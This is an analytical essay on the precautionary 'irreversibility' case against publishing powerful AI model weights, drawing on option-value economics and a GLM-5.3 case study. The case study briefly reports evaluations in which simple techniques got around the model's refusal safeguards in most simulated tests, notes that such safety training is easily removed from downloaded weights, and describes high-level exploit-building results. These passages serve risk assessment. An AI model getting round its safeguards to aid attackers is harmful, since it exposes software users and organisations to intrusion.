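# The irreversibility argument against releasing powerful AI tools widely

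## The argument and the terms it uses

The irreversibility argument is a precautionary case for limiting who can use a powerful artificial intelligence (AI) system. Its premise is that nobody can take back a dangerous capability once a developer has given it to everyone, whereas a developer or government that restricts a capability that turns out to be harmless can lift the restriction later. People who accept this premise conclude that uncertainty about a system's dangers is itself a reason to restrict it. AI companies and researchers have made versions of this argument since at least 2020, mostly in the debate over whether developers should publish their most capable models for anyone to download.

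### Weights and forms of access

The tools are mostly general-purpose models, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as models that can perform a wide variety of tasks. "Powerful" models are those at or near the frontier, meaning the most capable that exist at a given time. One example is Claude Mythos Preview, from the US company Anthropic. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the first model that could build sophisticated cyber exploits (programs that use a software flaw to break into a system) from start to finish without human help.

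A model's weights are the numerical parameters that store what it has learned and turn an input into an output. Bengio and colleagues put the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but the finished weights are just a file. The weights of gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI published in August 2025, take up about 61 gibibytes and fit on a single high-end graphics chip, according to the company's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

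A developer can keep that file private, let people use the model without giving them the file, or publish it. Bengio and colleagues list seven levels of access, but four broader forms are enough to follow the argument.

| Form of access | Who can use the model | What the developer can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | The developer's own staff | Anything | Google's Flamingo |
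| Selected users | People and organisations the developer approves | Monitor, change or end the use | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Hosted access | Customers or the public, through an app or programming interface | Monitor, change or end the use | OpenAI's GPT-3 |
| Open weights | Anyone with the file and suitable hardware | Publish a new version, but not withdraw existing copies | DeepSeek R1, Meta's Llama 4 |

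The important distinction is between hosted access and open weights. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), developers keep some operational control over hosted models but have none over models released with open weights. Open weights are not quite the same as open source, because most developers who publish weights withhold the training data and code, and some attach licence conditions.

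Publishing a model also does not immediately make it usable by everyone. In *Beyond Release*, Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) distinguish the release of a model from practical access to it. They calculated that running the largest version of Llama 3.1 on one's own machines, even at reduced numerical precision, took at least eight specialised chips, at an upfront cost of $200,000 or more. Users can rent such hardware, and smaller models run on a personal computer, but at first only people with money and skill can use the largest models.

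### Dual use and marginal risk

Most of the capabilities at issue are dual use, meaning they serve both protection and attack, or both ordinary work and serious harm. A model that finds flaws in software helps the engineer who wants to repair them and the intruder who wants to exploit them. Their requests can look the same, so even a developer that watches every query may struggle to tell the two users apart. The debate is therefore about who gets access as well as which abilities a model has.

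How dangerous a release is depends on what people could already do without it. The risk a release adds is usually called marginal risk, and *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard method for assessing it. An analyst first identifies the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models and the defences already in place. The analyst then assesses how much risk open models add, how easily new defences could handle it, and which assumptions the assessment rests on. If a model gives facts about a pathogen that are also on Wikipedia, it adds little risk, however alarming the output looks in isolation.

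Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to seven published studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six. They also worked through two cases themselves. They judged the marginal risk low for automated discovery of software flaws, since attackers already had good tools and defenders could use the same models. They judged it considerable for sexual images of real people made without their consent, because users could adapt open image models to depict a particular person and easily get around any safeguards. The judgment about software flaws dates from early 2024. By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues were reporting that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had strong abilities to build complete exploits on its own.

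The marginal risk of a release depends heavily on the baseline. A new open model may add almost no risk compared with the open models already in circulation, yet add a lot compared with a world in which all such models stayed behind hosted services. Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable when compared with the previous release, can compound into a large one. Kapoor and colleagues note that their method is not a complete guide to release decisions, because it doesn't weigh benefits against risks or consider what would be lost by not releasing. It also leaves out dangers that nobody has thought of yet. The irreversibility argument is largely about what to do when such dangers make the marginal risk unknown and the release would be permanent.

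### The six premises

Set out in full, the argument has six premises and a conclusion.

1. Nobody can recall a capability after its wide release.
2. Under uncertainty, the step that keeps later choices open has extra value.
3. Withholding a tool keeps its capability scarce.
4. The time gained brings knowledge of the danger or protection against it.
5. Those who set a limit can lift it if it proves too strict.
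6. Restriction does no irreversible harm of comparable size.

Therefore, when unsure, restrict.

Short versions of the argument usually include only the claims that release is permanent and restriction is not (premises 1 and 5). Those claims alone don't justify restriction. A reversible step is worth taking only if it achieves something, so the capability must stay scarce and somebody must use the delay. If restriction also did permanent damage on a similar scale, the same reasoning would count against it.

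Any one of the premises can fail while the other five hold. A provider can end wide release through a hosted service, so premise 1 is not true of every tool with millions of users. The value of keeping a choice open, which economists call option value, may be smaller than the benefits people lose by waiting. If a developer holds back a model, a competitor may publish a close substitute a month later, and then the capability is no longer scarce. A delay achieves nothing if nobody uses it to test the model or repair vulnerable software. A regulator may have the legal power to relax a rule but never feel enough pressure to do so. A limit may also keep a tool from a security team that would have used it to prevent lasting harm, and lifting the limit later does not undo that harm.

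### Who argues this way

OpenAI (2024) gave one of the plainest accounts of the reasoning in a comment to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which had asked for views on models with widely available weights. In 2019, the company worried that GPT-2, an early text generator, might be useful for writing fraudulent emails, so it published the model in stages and released the full weights after seeing no significant misuse. A year later, it offered the much more capable GPT-3 only as a hosted service. OpenAI explained at the time that it could not easily predict what people would do with the model, so a hosted service whose reach it could broaden over time seemed safer than an open release "where access cannot be adjusted if it turns out to have harmful applications".

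That explanation contains most of the argument: release is permanent, its consequences are uncertain, and the company can widen access later. OpenAI also gave an example of what control had made possible. It and Microsoft had detected and disrupted state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4. The company argued that if the weights had been public, those groups could have run the models on their own hardware without dealing with OpenAI.

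The example supports the claim that hosted access can be ended, but it does not show that the hackers were left without a substitute. OpenAI also said that selling access helped pay for its research, so precaution was not the only reason for the GPT-3 decision. It wrote that frontier capabilities would eventually spread widely, and that limiting access first was meant to give operators of critical infrastructure and others time and motivation to prepare.

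OpenAI raised the same concern when it prepared its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In July 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, postponed the launch for more safety tests because "once weights are out, they can't be pulled back" (Gizmodo, 2025). Before publishing gpt-oss in August, OpenAI trained versions of the larger model to be as dangerous as it could make them in biology and cybersecurity. It concluded that even these versions stayed below its threshold for "High" capability, and that on most of the biological tests, at least one existing open model came close to matching the modified version. OpenAI then published the models because it had found that the marginal risk of doing so was low.

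Companies that sell hosted access have a commercial reason to like this argument, so support from others is more telling. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) wrote *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* for Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.ai, which develops GLM-5.3 and publishes its own weights. They call it a defining feature of the field that a developer can open a closed model later, but "open-weight models cannot be retroactively closed". They infer that a capability should count as dangerous at a lower level in an open-weight model than in a hosted one, and that developers should suspend a release that crosses certain red lines. They also list many benefits of openness, and they prefer staged release or access for vetted users to refusing release outright. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, go further, arguing that frontier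 weights should not be public at all, though they recommend open weights for less capable models meant for teaching.

A person can accept that release is permanent and still reject a general rule of restriction. In July 2026, during a dispute over rules for open weights, Anthropic agreed that developers cannot withdraw published weights but denied ever seeking a ban on open-weight models. It called for mandatory safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, and wanted the tests to settle whether open models pose a greater risk. On that view, uncertainty is a reason to test before release, and restrictions should come only after the results.

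### Weak and strong precaution

The irreversibility argument belongs to a family of rules called the precautionary principle, which permit or require protective action before scientists have established that something is harmful. The principle took shape in West German environmental policy in the 1970s. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, notes that the principle has more than twenty definitions and arranges the main ones by strictness.

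The best-known weak form is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It states that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage, lack of full scientific certainty ...". This wording is fairly modest. It rules out one excuse for inaction, covers only grave threats, takes cost into account and does not specify who bears the burden of proof.

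The strong form appears in the Wingspread Statement, which 32 scientists, philosophers, lawyers and activists signed in the United States in 1998. It calls for precaution against any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not, and does not mention cost. It also places the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Kaivanto identifies a still stricter version, under which an activity must wait until evidence shows that the damage "will not occur". Read literally, this requires complete certainty, which no open-weight release could provide. OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss, for example, supported the claim that the model fell below a threshold, but they did not show that nobody will ever use it to do harm.

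Kaivanto defends the weak form for AI and treats it as a comparison of two errors. A regulator can wrongly block an innovation, in which case society loses its benefits, or wrongly let it spread, in which case society bears the harm. In Kaivanto's model, the regulator should block the innovation when the expected loss from wrongly blocking it is small enough relative to the expected loss from wrongly allowing it, and should permit it when that ratio is large enough. In between, the best policy is to wait and monitor. The width of this middle zone depends on how well the regulator can use current science to distinguish dangerous cases from safe ones. If the regulator cannot distinguish them at all, the zone disappears, and the best policy is to avoid the error with the larger expected loss.

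With all six premises, the irreversibility argument is a weak-form argument, because premise 6 is a claim about the downsides of restriction that a critic can dispute with evidence. Someone who holds the strong form can drop that premise and ask the developer to prove safety. But an opponent may then ask those who want the restriction to prove that it is safe, since restriction can also harm people's health, for example by keeping a useful medical tool from them.

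### Three replies

The main objections concern what restriction does while it lasts. One is that its harms can outlast it, because ending a limit does not produce the research and firms it prevented. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) warns of a "new form of digital feudalism" if the best models stay behind paywalls. Another is that restriction concentrates offensive capability, the ability to attack others with a tool, among those allowed access. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, objects that people with the full model hold far more power than people who reach it through a restricted service, and Toh and Jain concede that their own scheme has this drawback. The last is that enforcement may be hard to undo, since agencies, secret thresholds and habits of control can persist after the original worry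 has faded. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, says the question of who may use frontier models is already moving out of open politics.

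## In what sense a released AI tool cannot be recalled

Every decision is irreversible in the literal sense, because time runs in one direction, as the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein explains in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008). A person who spends an afternoon playing tennis never gets that afternoon back. If an oil project in Alaska starts five years late, nobody gets the oil when it would otherwise have come. Likewise, a developer that publishes an AI model in August cannot undo having done so, and if it waits until September instead, its users lose a month of work with the model. In this sense, irreversibility counts equally against release and restriction.

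### Two useful meanings of the word

Sunstein finds two narrower meanings of irreversibility that separate some losses from others. One, from environmental economics, concerns future flexibility. A landowner can put off felling an old forest but cannot undo it. Sunstein argues that when people are unsure what a decision will cause and expect to learn more, it makes sense to give something up now to keep the choice open.

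The other meaning comes from environmental ethics and concerns things that have no substitute. If a species of tiger dies out, people lose something that neither money nor another animal can replace. Sunstein adds that a unique thing is not infinitely valuable, since people routinely make trade-offs involving friends, beaches and endangered animals. Concern for flexibility is a reason to spend extra on precaution, but concern for uniqueness doesn't favor any particular policy and is only a reason to notice what kind of thing would be lost. He later applied both ideas to public health problems such as the overuse of antibiotics in *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010).

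Publishing a model's weights fits the first meaning well, because it leaves the developer with fewer choices. It fits the second poorly, because the file isn't unique once anyone can copy it, and downloading it destroys nothing irreplaceable. The second meaning applies only if someone later uses the model to destroy something that can't be replaced, such as a human life.

An irreversible loss can also be minor. Sunstein gives the example of losing a wisdom tooth, which is permanent but doesn't take a special principle to guard against. American courts similarly require a plaintiff who wants a project halted before trial to show that the harm would be serious as well as irreparable. The release of many open-weight models is permanent but not serious in this sense. OpenAI cannot recall GPT-2, for example, but has little reason to want to.

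Reversibility is also usually a matter of degree. People can replant a forest or restore damaged land, so the practical question is often how much the restoration costs. A company can likewise withdraw a bank deposit in full and recover part of the price of a van by selling it, but it can't recover the money it spent on an advertising campaign, which economists call a sunk cost. Sunstein points out that precautions have sunk costs too, so there may be irreversible losses on both sides of a decision.

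*Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) adds that even where people can do something to repair a loss, it may not be enough, or outsiders may never know whether it was enough. This applies to published weights, because even if every known holder of a file promised to delete it, the developer could not check whether they had.

A release can be defined as irreversible if nobody can restore the earlier situation soon enough to matter and without excessive expense or harm. For an AI model, the earlier situation is that the developer decided who could run it.

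### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) that when a developer publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the ability to detect and disrupt misuse, improve safeguards as people find weaknesses in them, control who has access, and withdraw the model.

The developer of a hosted model can detect misuse because every request passes through its servers. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses automated systems to screen requests for signs of hacking or biological weapons work. The company can then close the account. When users run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer can't see their requests, so it can't stop misuse and loses much of the evidence about whether misuse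 is happening.

Safeguards are also harder to maintain once a model's weights are released. Some safeguards are separate programs that check requests and answers on a hosted service, and the developer can improve these for all users at once. The developer builds in others by training the model to refuse harmful requests. According to AISI, people who have the weights can often reverse that training easily. A developer that discovers a weakness can publish a better version, but anyone who prefers the weaker one can keep it.

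The developer also loses control of access. A licence can forbid certain uses, and a later section considers whether a government could enforce such terms, but the developer cannot turn off a copy. If the developer and the main download sites took the file down, they would probably deter some casual users, but anyone who already had a copy could keep using it and pass it to others.

After releasing a model, the developer can still offer a hosted version with stronger safeguards, and it can decide not to publish its next model. It can therefore reverse its policy of publishing, though not any individual release, and so limit the damage to models it has already published.

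Users often want the permanence that worries other people. AISI lists it among the benefits of open weights, because a model that providers cannot change or discontinue is a dependable base for other work. AISI also notes that people can run such a model without sending data to anyone. Sunstein uses the term "precommitment value" for what people will pay to remove their own or someone else's freedom to change course. A firm that builds a product on open weights, for example, knows that the developer can't raise the price or retire the model a year later.

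### GLM-5.3

Z.ai's GLM-5.3 is a useful real case because the company briefly kept control of the model and then gave it up. Z.ai announced the model in August 2026. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), it had trained GLM-5.3 to find software vulnerabilities by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known vulnerabilities, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn real vulnerabilities into working attacks, only those two scored higher among the models Z.ai tested.

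Z.ai at first gave access only to selected security partners. In a news report on the launch, Eduardo Baptista and Laurie Chen (2026) quoted Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, who knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly given safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* recounts that after two weeks of safety evaluation with the partners, Z.ai published the weights under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute them with almost no conditions. During those two weeks the company could have strengthened the safeguards, narrowed access or cancelled the release. After publication it could do none of this for the copies people had downloaded.

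Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai had added systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained the model to reject malicious tasks. Screening and monitoring work only when Z.ai, or another company that chooses to use them, runs the model. The effects of the training remain in the weights when others download them, but AISI describes this kind of safeguard as easy to reverse.

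On 29 September Anthropic published its own assessment, the report by Fasano and colleagues. They found that simple techniques got around GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests, while the same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. They concluded that the release had significantly increased the cyber capabilities available to malicious actors, though they accepted that defenders could benefit too.

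Anthropic sells hosted access to competing models, so it gains if customers or governments come to distrust open weights. Lawfare, a US publication on law and national security, observed in July 2026 that capable open-weight models undermine the business of the leading American labs. It also repeated an anonymous source's claim to Axios that those labs or their allies ask the Trump administration for a ban every few months. Anthropic has denied seeking one.

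Two other groups of testers support the capability finding. Twelve days before Anthropic's report came out, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attacks at least once in simulations run by the security firm Irregular. That was Irregular's best result for an openly available model, though the model never completed the other ten attacks.

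Critics of Anthropic's position mostly dispute how serious the danger is. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) quotes his own earlier argument that little had visibly changed more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He had also written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Claude Mythos Preview had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents, but thought they would be a faster version of existing trouble rather than a new kind of disaster.

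Lambert wrote the later piece on 30 October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He still largely stood by his view but was nervous about it, and he conceded that "fine" undersold the expensive and difficult changes ahead for anyone who had not expected a turbulent period. It is hard to tell how much GLM-5.3 contributed to October's events, because people also use closed models to find vulnerabilities and nobody can see how people use private copies. That makes both Anthropic's warning and Lambert's first reply difficult to test.

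Other critics argue that openness itself protects people. *When Guardrails Go Wrong*, a column on DeepLearning.AI, points to an accidental attack on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, as an example of open models making cyber defence easier. It also accuses closed labs of lobbying against competitors. Elizabeth Seger of the Tony Blair Institute for Global Change, whom Newsroom America cites, thinks the clearest argument for open models is that they prevent a mass concentration of power. None of these critics denies that the copies of GLM-5.3 are out of Z.ai's control, but they argue that this does less harm than Anthropic fears or brings benefits worth having.

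### Harder cases

GLM-5.3 fits the definition easily. Other cases fit it only in part.

Hosted access to a powerful model is much easier to reverse than publication, but it is not perfectly reversible. If a developer shuts down a hosted service after a month, nobody can run the model any more, so the developer has recalled it in the ordinary sense. But its users still have the code they wrote with it and the vulnerabilities they found. They may also have saved its answers and used them to train another model, a technique called distillation. Lawfare describes the leading American labs as furious about rivals doing this. It also quotes Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, who did not think distillation could explain away the performance of Kimi K3, a large Chinese model. Some of a hosted model's capability can outlive the service, but a rival needs its own data, chips and skill to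 use it.

A developer might instead publish a training method and keep the weights private. This is as permanent as releasing the weights, because the developer can't make researchers forget a method they have read. But those researchers must still pay to train a model, whereas anyone with released weights needs only suitable hardware to run one. Z.ai's account of how GLM-5.3 was trained on cyber tasks gives competitors an approach to try but saves them little of the training cost. A published method therefore spreads a capability slowly, and at first only to rich organisations, which leaves more time to respond.

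Newer models can make an old release unimportant. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when Z.ai published it on 16 June 2026, with cyber capabilities similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, a closed model from February. By early September anyone could download GLM-5.3. If Z.ai had then somehow deleted every copy of GLM-5.2, an attacker could have switched to the newer model. The power to recall GLM-5.2 had lost most of its value within three months. (How fast substitutes appear in general is the subject of a later section.)

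An overtaken model matters less compared with other models, but it is still as capable as it was. In one AISI test, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled. AISI estimated that a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $85 with Opus 4.6. A better open model doesn't stop anyone from using GLM-5.2 to attempt the same 11 steps at the same price. Users can also retrain an old model or combine it with others, so a copy may become more useful to an attacker after its release.

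Some models are too large for most people to run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of one such model, Kimi K3, on 27 July 2026. Spheron's *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters in a 1.56-terabyte file, more than twenty times the size of gpt-oss-120b. Moonshot recommends running it on at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that run large AI models. Very few people own that much hardware, so one might think that Kimi K3 has not really reached the public and that its release is reversible in practice.

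The figure of 64 accelerators overstates the barrier. Northflank, a company that sells cloud computing, cautioned before the release that this number was a recommendation for production use and not a confirmed minimum. The chip maker AMD then described a working set-up with eight of its MI355X chips, each of which would hold about 195 gigabytes of the model. Most individuals can't afford eight such chips, but a mid-sized company, a government or a well-funded criminal group can, and others can rent them. The barrier also applies only to running the model. Somebody could keep the file on a two-terabyte drive until suitable chips become cheaper. Hardware costs slow the spread of Kimi K3, but Moonshot can't raise them if the model proves dangerous.

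Defences can also catch up. Lambert describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to create a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it. He stresses that an attacker would still have to get people to the site. Once Firefox's developers fix the flaw and users install the update, the attack stops working, although every copy of GLM-5.3 is as capable as before. Attackers can still use those copies to search for other flaws. Lambert expects the number of discovered vulnerabilities to keep rising for a long time before it levels off, while more people and money go into repairs. If defenders repair flaws faster than attackers find new ones, the danger from those copies will shrink without any recall.

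Defences of this kind don't exist for every misuse. A person whose face appears in a fake sexual image cannot install an update that protects them from image models. Websites can remove the picture and police can prosecute whoever made it, but the model can still produce more just as easily.

### Which part is permanent

The permanent part of a release is that copies exist outside the developer's control. In principle every holder could delete the file, but no developer could find all the holders or confirm that they had all deleted it. By the definition above, this makes publishing a widely downloaded model irreversible.

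The advantage that a copy gives an attacker changes after the release, because it depends on what targets have done to protect themselves and what other tools the attacker could use. An attacker with GLM-5.3 in September 2026 could look for flaws that few people had searched for with comparable tools. The same file may be worth much less to an attacker in 2028, after defenders have spent years using similar or better models on the same software. Premise 1 of the irreversibility argument, that nobody can recall a capability after its wide release, is therefore true if "capability" means the ability to run the model, but false if it means a lasting advantage over defenders.

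The harm from a released tool does not necessarily last as long as its copies or the advantage they give. A temporary advantage can cause permanent harm if someone uses it to kill people or to publish private medical records. Most copies of GPT-2 have presumably caused no serious harm, even though copies can be permanent. Some harm is only partly reversible. For example, a company that loses a week of business to an attack can resume work but can't get back the lost time.

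The fact that copies are permanent matters most when they stay dangerous for a long time or could quickly do grave and lasting harm. A developer considering a release has to estimate how long the danger would last and how severe the harm could be. If a model would help attackers contaminate a city's water supply, six months of danger is a strong reason to wait, even if engineers would eventually secure every treatment plant. The same six months would be a nuisance if attackers could only use the model to deface websites.

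### Persistence through adoption

Copies of a released model persist because nobody can find them all. A model can also persist because people depend on it, even when its users are known. According to Newsroom America, businesses like open models because they can run them on their own machines, retrain them and combine them, usually at a lower cost.

Companies that adapt a model can also find it hard to remove. A company may retrain the model on its own data, write software that relies on the model's particular behaviour and test the whole system. Much of that spending is a sunk cost, and the company must repeat some of the work if it changes models. Sunstein describes a similar effect in government, drawing on a 1989 opinion in which Stephen Breyer, then a federal appeals judge, observed that officials are less willing to tear down a nearly complete project than to abandon one they have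 just begun.

This kind of dependence also weakens the claim that developers can easily reverse hosted access. Once thousands of firms have built products on a hosted model, the provider can technically still shut it down overnight, but doing so would disrupt those firms' business and probably bring lawsuits and political pressure.

Companies' adoption of a model is difficult, but not impossible, to reverse. A government willing to accept the disruption could give firms a deadline for replacing the model and send inspectors to check that they had complied. These steps would not remove copies on private drives.

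## Why uncertainty can favour waiting before an irreversible step

The irreversibility argument's second premise is that, under uncertainty, a step that keeps later choices open has extra value. This idea comes from environmental economics. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued for it in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

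As Sunstein explains, Arrow and Fisher imagined a virgin redwood forest that the authorities could either keep for recreation or open to clear-cut logging. New information helps the authorities only if they have kept the forest, because they can still log it if they discover that few people care about it. Once they have allowed logging, they gain nothing from discovering that people value the forest more than anyone expected.

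An ordinary comparison of expected values (averages weighted by probability) omits the advantage of waiting because it assumes that everyone must decide now, with current knowledge. Arrow and Fisher argued that analysts should reduce the expected benefits of an irreversible decision to account for the options it destroys. They concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the activity to some extent.

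### A worked example

Suppose a developer has built a powerful AI tool and must either publish its weights now or restrict it for one period. The figures below are invented and measure net benefit to society in arbitrary units.

If the developer releases the tool now, people gain 10 in period one. In period two, there is a 0.8 chance that the tool proves safe and people gain another 10, and a 0.2 chance that it proves dangerous and society loses 60 through misuse. The expected result for period two is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 60 = −4, so the expected total from releasing now is 10 − 4 = 6.

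If the developer restricts the tool, nobody gains anything in period one. If testers then find out by the start of period two whether the tool is safe, the developer releases it if it is safe and holds it back if it is dangerous. The expected total is 0.8 × 10 = 8, which is 2 more than from releasing the tool in period one.

A developer who ignored the coming information would make the opposite choice. With today's knowledge, releasing the tool in period two has an expected value of −4, so a developer who had learned nothing by then would keep it restricted and get 0. Releasing now, with an expected value of 6, would therefore look clearly better than waiting.

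| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (chance 0.8) | Period two if dangerous (chance 0.2) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 10 | 10 | −60 | 6 |
| Restrict, learn the truth, then decide | 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Restrict and learn nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The result depends on irreversibility as well as learning. If the developer could fully recall the tool as soon as testers found it dangerous, release would bring 10 in period one, another 10 in period two if the tool was safe, and no loss if it wasn't. The expected total would be 18, so the developer should release the tool and monitor it. Hosted access is closer to this case than open weights are.

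The same comparison works for any numbers. Let *b* be the benefit of the tool in period one, *s* its benefit in period two if it is safe, *L* the loss if it is dangerous, and *p* the chance that it is dangerous.

- Release now: *b* + (1 − *p*)*s* − *pL*
- Restrict, learn the truth, then decide: (1 − *p*)*s*

Restriction is better when the expected harm it prevents, *pL*, exceeds the benefit people give up by waiting, *b*. In the example, *pL* is 0.2 × 60 = 12 and *b* is 10. The later benefit of a safe tool, *s*, doesn't affect the choice because people receive it in period two either way.

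### Two meanings of option value

Economists use "option value" for two different quantities, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how they are related. One is quasi-option value, from the work of Arrow, Fisher, Henry and Hanemann. It is the value of expecting to learn, given that one has postponed the irreversible step. In the example it is 8, because restricting is worth 8 with learning and 0 without it.

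The other quantity, from Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's work on business investment, is the net gain from being able to wait over having to choose now or never. Here that gain is only 2, because a developer who could not wait would release the tool and expect 6.

Either number leads to the right decision if used correctly. Waiting is better if the quasi-option value exceeds the net present value of acting now, which is the expected gain from release over never releasing. Here it does, since 8 is more than 6. (In some problems, a postponed project would be worth doing even if nobody learned anything. Traeger adds that value to the quasi-option value before making the comparison, but in this example it is zero.) With Dixit and Pindyck's measure, waiting is better if the number is positive.

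Defending a restriction by quoting only the gross option value of 8 makes the restriction sound four times as valuable as it is. Society should give up at most 2 to keep this choice open, beyond the benefits already lost in period one.

A positive quasi-option value doesn't by itself justify waiting either. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and later pays either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Waiting to learn the payoff always has some value, but the decision-maker should still start the project immediately if a benefit in the next period is worth less than two thirds of the same benefit today.

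### What the result depends on

The example favours restriction only because testers learn during period one whether the tool is safe, and the developer is free to act on what they learn. If testers can't tell a safe tool from a dangerous one, or if the limit stays in place after they show that the tool is safe, restriction is worth 0.

For waiting to be the better choice, the developer must also lose little by delaying. If the tool would bring 15 in period one instead of 10, perhaps because it speeds up urgent medical research, release is worth 11 and restriction is still worth 8. The developer should then publish, despite a one-in-five chance of regretting it.

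The original result also applied to fairly simple choices. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, explain that Arrow, Fisher and Henry established it for all-or-nothing decisions and for cases in which benefits rise linearly with the size of the investment. Researchers have disputed since 1980 whether it holds when people can choose any amount and benefits follow a curve. In a paper that year, Larry Epstein argued that the effect fails whenever the first decision directly changes the benefits of the second.

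Narain and colleagues think the effect holds more widely than that. They reworked one of Epstein's own examples, about a firm that must buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, and argued that the effect still holds there. They think the real exceptions are special cases that probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also reports that the effect holds widely, with one exception: it can fail when people are very reluctant to trade benefits in one period for benefits in another.

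Publishing a particular set of weights is close to an all-or-nothing choice, so this dispute hardly affects it. The dispute matters more for decisions of degree, such as how many customers should have hosted access to a model or how strict a licensing rule should be.

### The Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle

In *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, Sunstein (2006) turned this reasoning into a rule for regulators, the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this principle, regulators who lack information about the size and likelihood of an irreversible harm should buy an "option" to prevent it later.

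Keeping a choice open is like holding a financial option. An investor can pay for the right to buy a share at a fixed price within the next six months, and may never use that right. A regulator usually gets a similar option by taking a precaution. Sunstein cites the American judge Richard Posner, who argued that modest cuts in greenhouse gas emissions now would make it possible to slow global warming at a lower cost later. In the AI example, people give up 10 in period one in exchange for the option.

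Sunstein thinks the right "irreversibility premium", the amount regulators should pay to stay flexible, depends on the details, and he doesn't give a figure. He thinks regulators should prefer the flexible approach only if it isn't too costly.

Sunstein also warns that regulators often face irreversible harms on all sides of a problem, and that regulation itself may cause some of them. For example, restricting fossil fuels may make a country more dependent on nuclear power, which has irreversible dangers of its own.

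A small lasting loss can reverse the result of the AI example. Suppose that restricting the tool for one period forces a research group to close, and that society loses 3 as a result, whether or not the tool is safe. Restriction is then worth 5, while release is still worth 6. Any lasting loss greater than 2 would make release the better choice.

Sunstein doesn't treat this as a general objection to precaution. On climate change, he concluded that the irreversible losses from warming justified spending more on cutting emissions, even though that spending is irreversible too. He reached that conclusion by comparing the likely losses on both sides, and a regulator can't make that comparison by showing only that one of the losses is permanent.

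### Pindyck's model

Pindyck (2001), in *Optimal Timing Problems in Environmental Economics*, shows how such a comparison can work when damage persists but preventing it also has sunk costs. In his simplest model, a society emits 300,000 tons of a pollutant each year, which builds up and decays at 2% a year. The society can pay $2 billion, which it can't recover, to end its emissions permanently.

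In Pindyck's model, each ton in the environment initially does $20 of harm a year. After ten years that figure will change permanently to either $10 or $30, with equal probability. The society can adopt the protective policy now, or wait ten years and adopt it only if the harm turns out to be high. Waiting here means leaving the pollution unrestricted, whereas in the AI example it meant withholding the tool. The irreversible step in the AI example was the release, but in this model the policy is irreversible too.

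By an ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the policy would be worth adopting immediately, because it would cost $2 billion and prevent harm worth $2.5 billion in today's money, at a discount rate of 4% a year. But this analysis leaves out the option of waiting to see how harmful the pollution is.

A society that acts now pays $2 billion for certain. One that waits has a one-in-two chance of paying $2 billion ten years from now, an expected cost with a present value of about $0.67 billion. Pindyck calls the $1.33 billion difference the opportunity cost of acting now.

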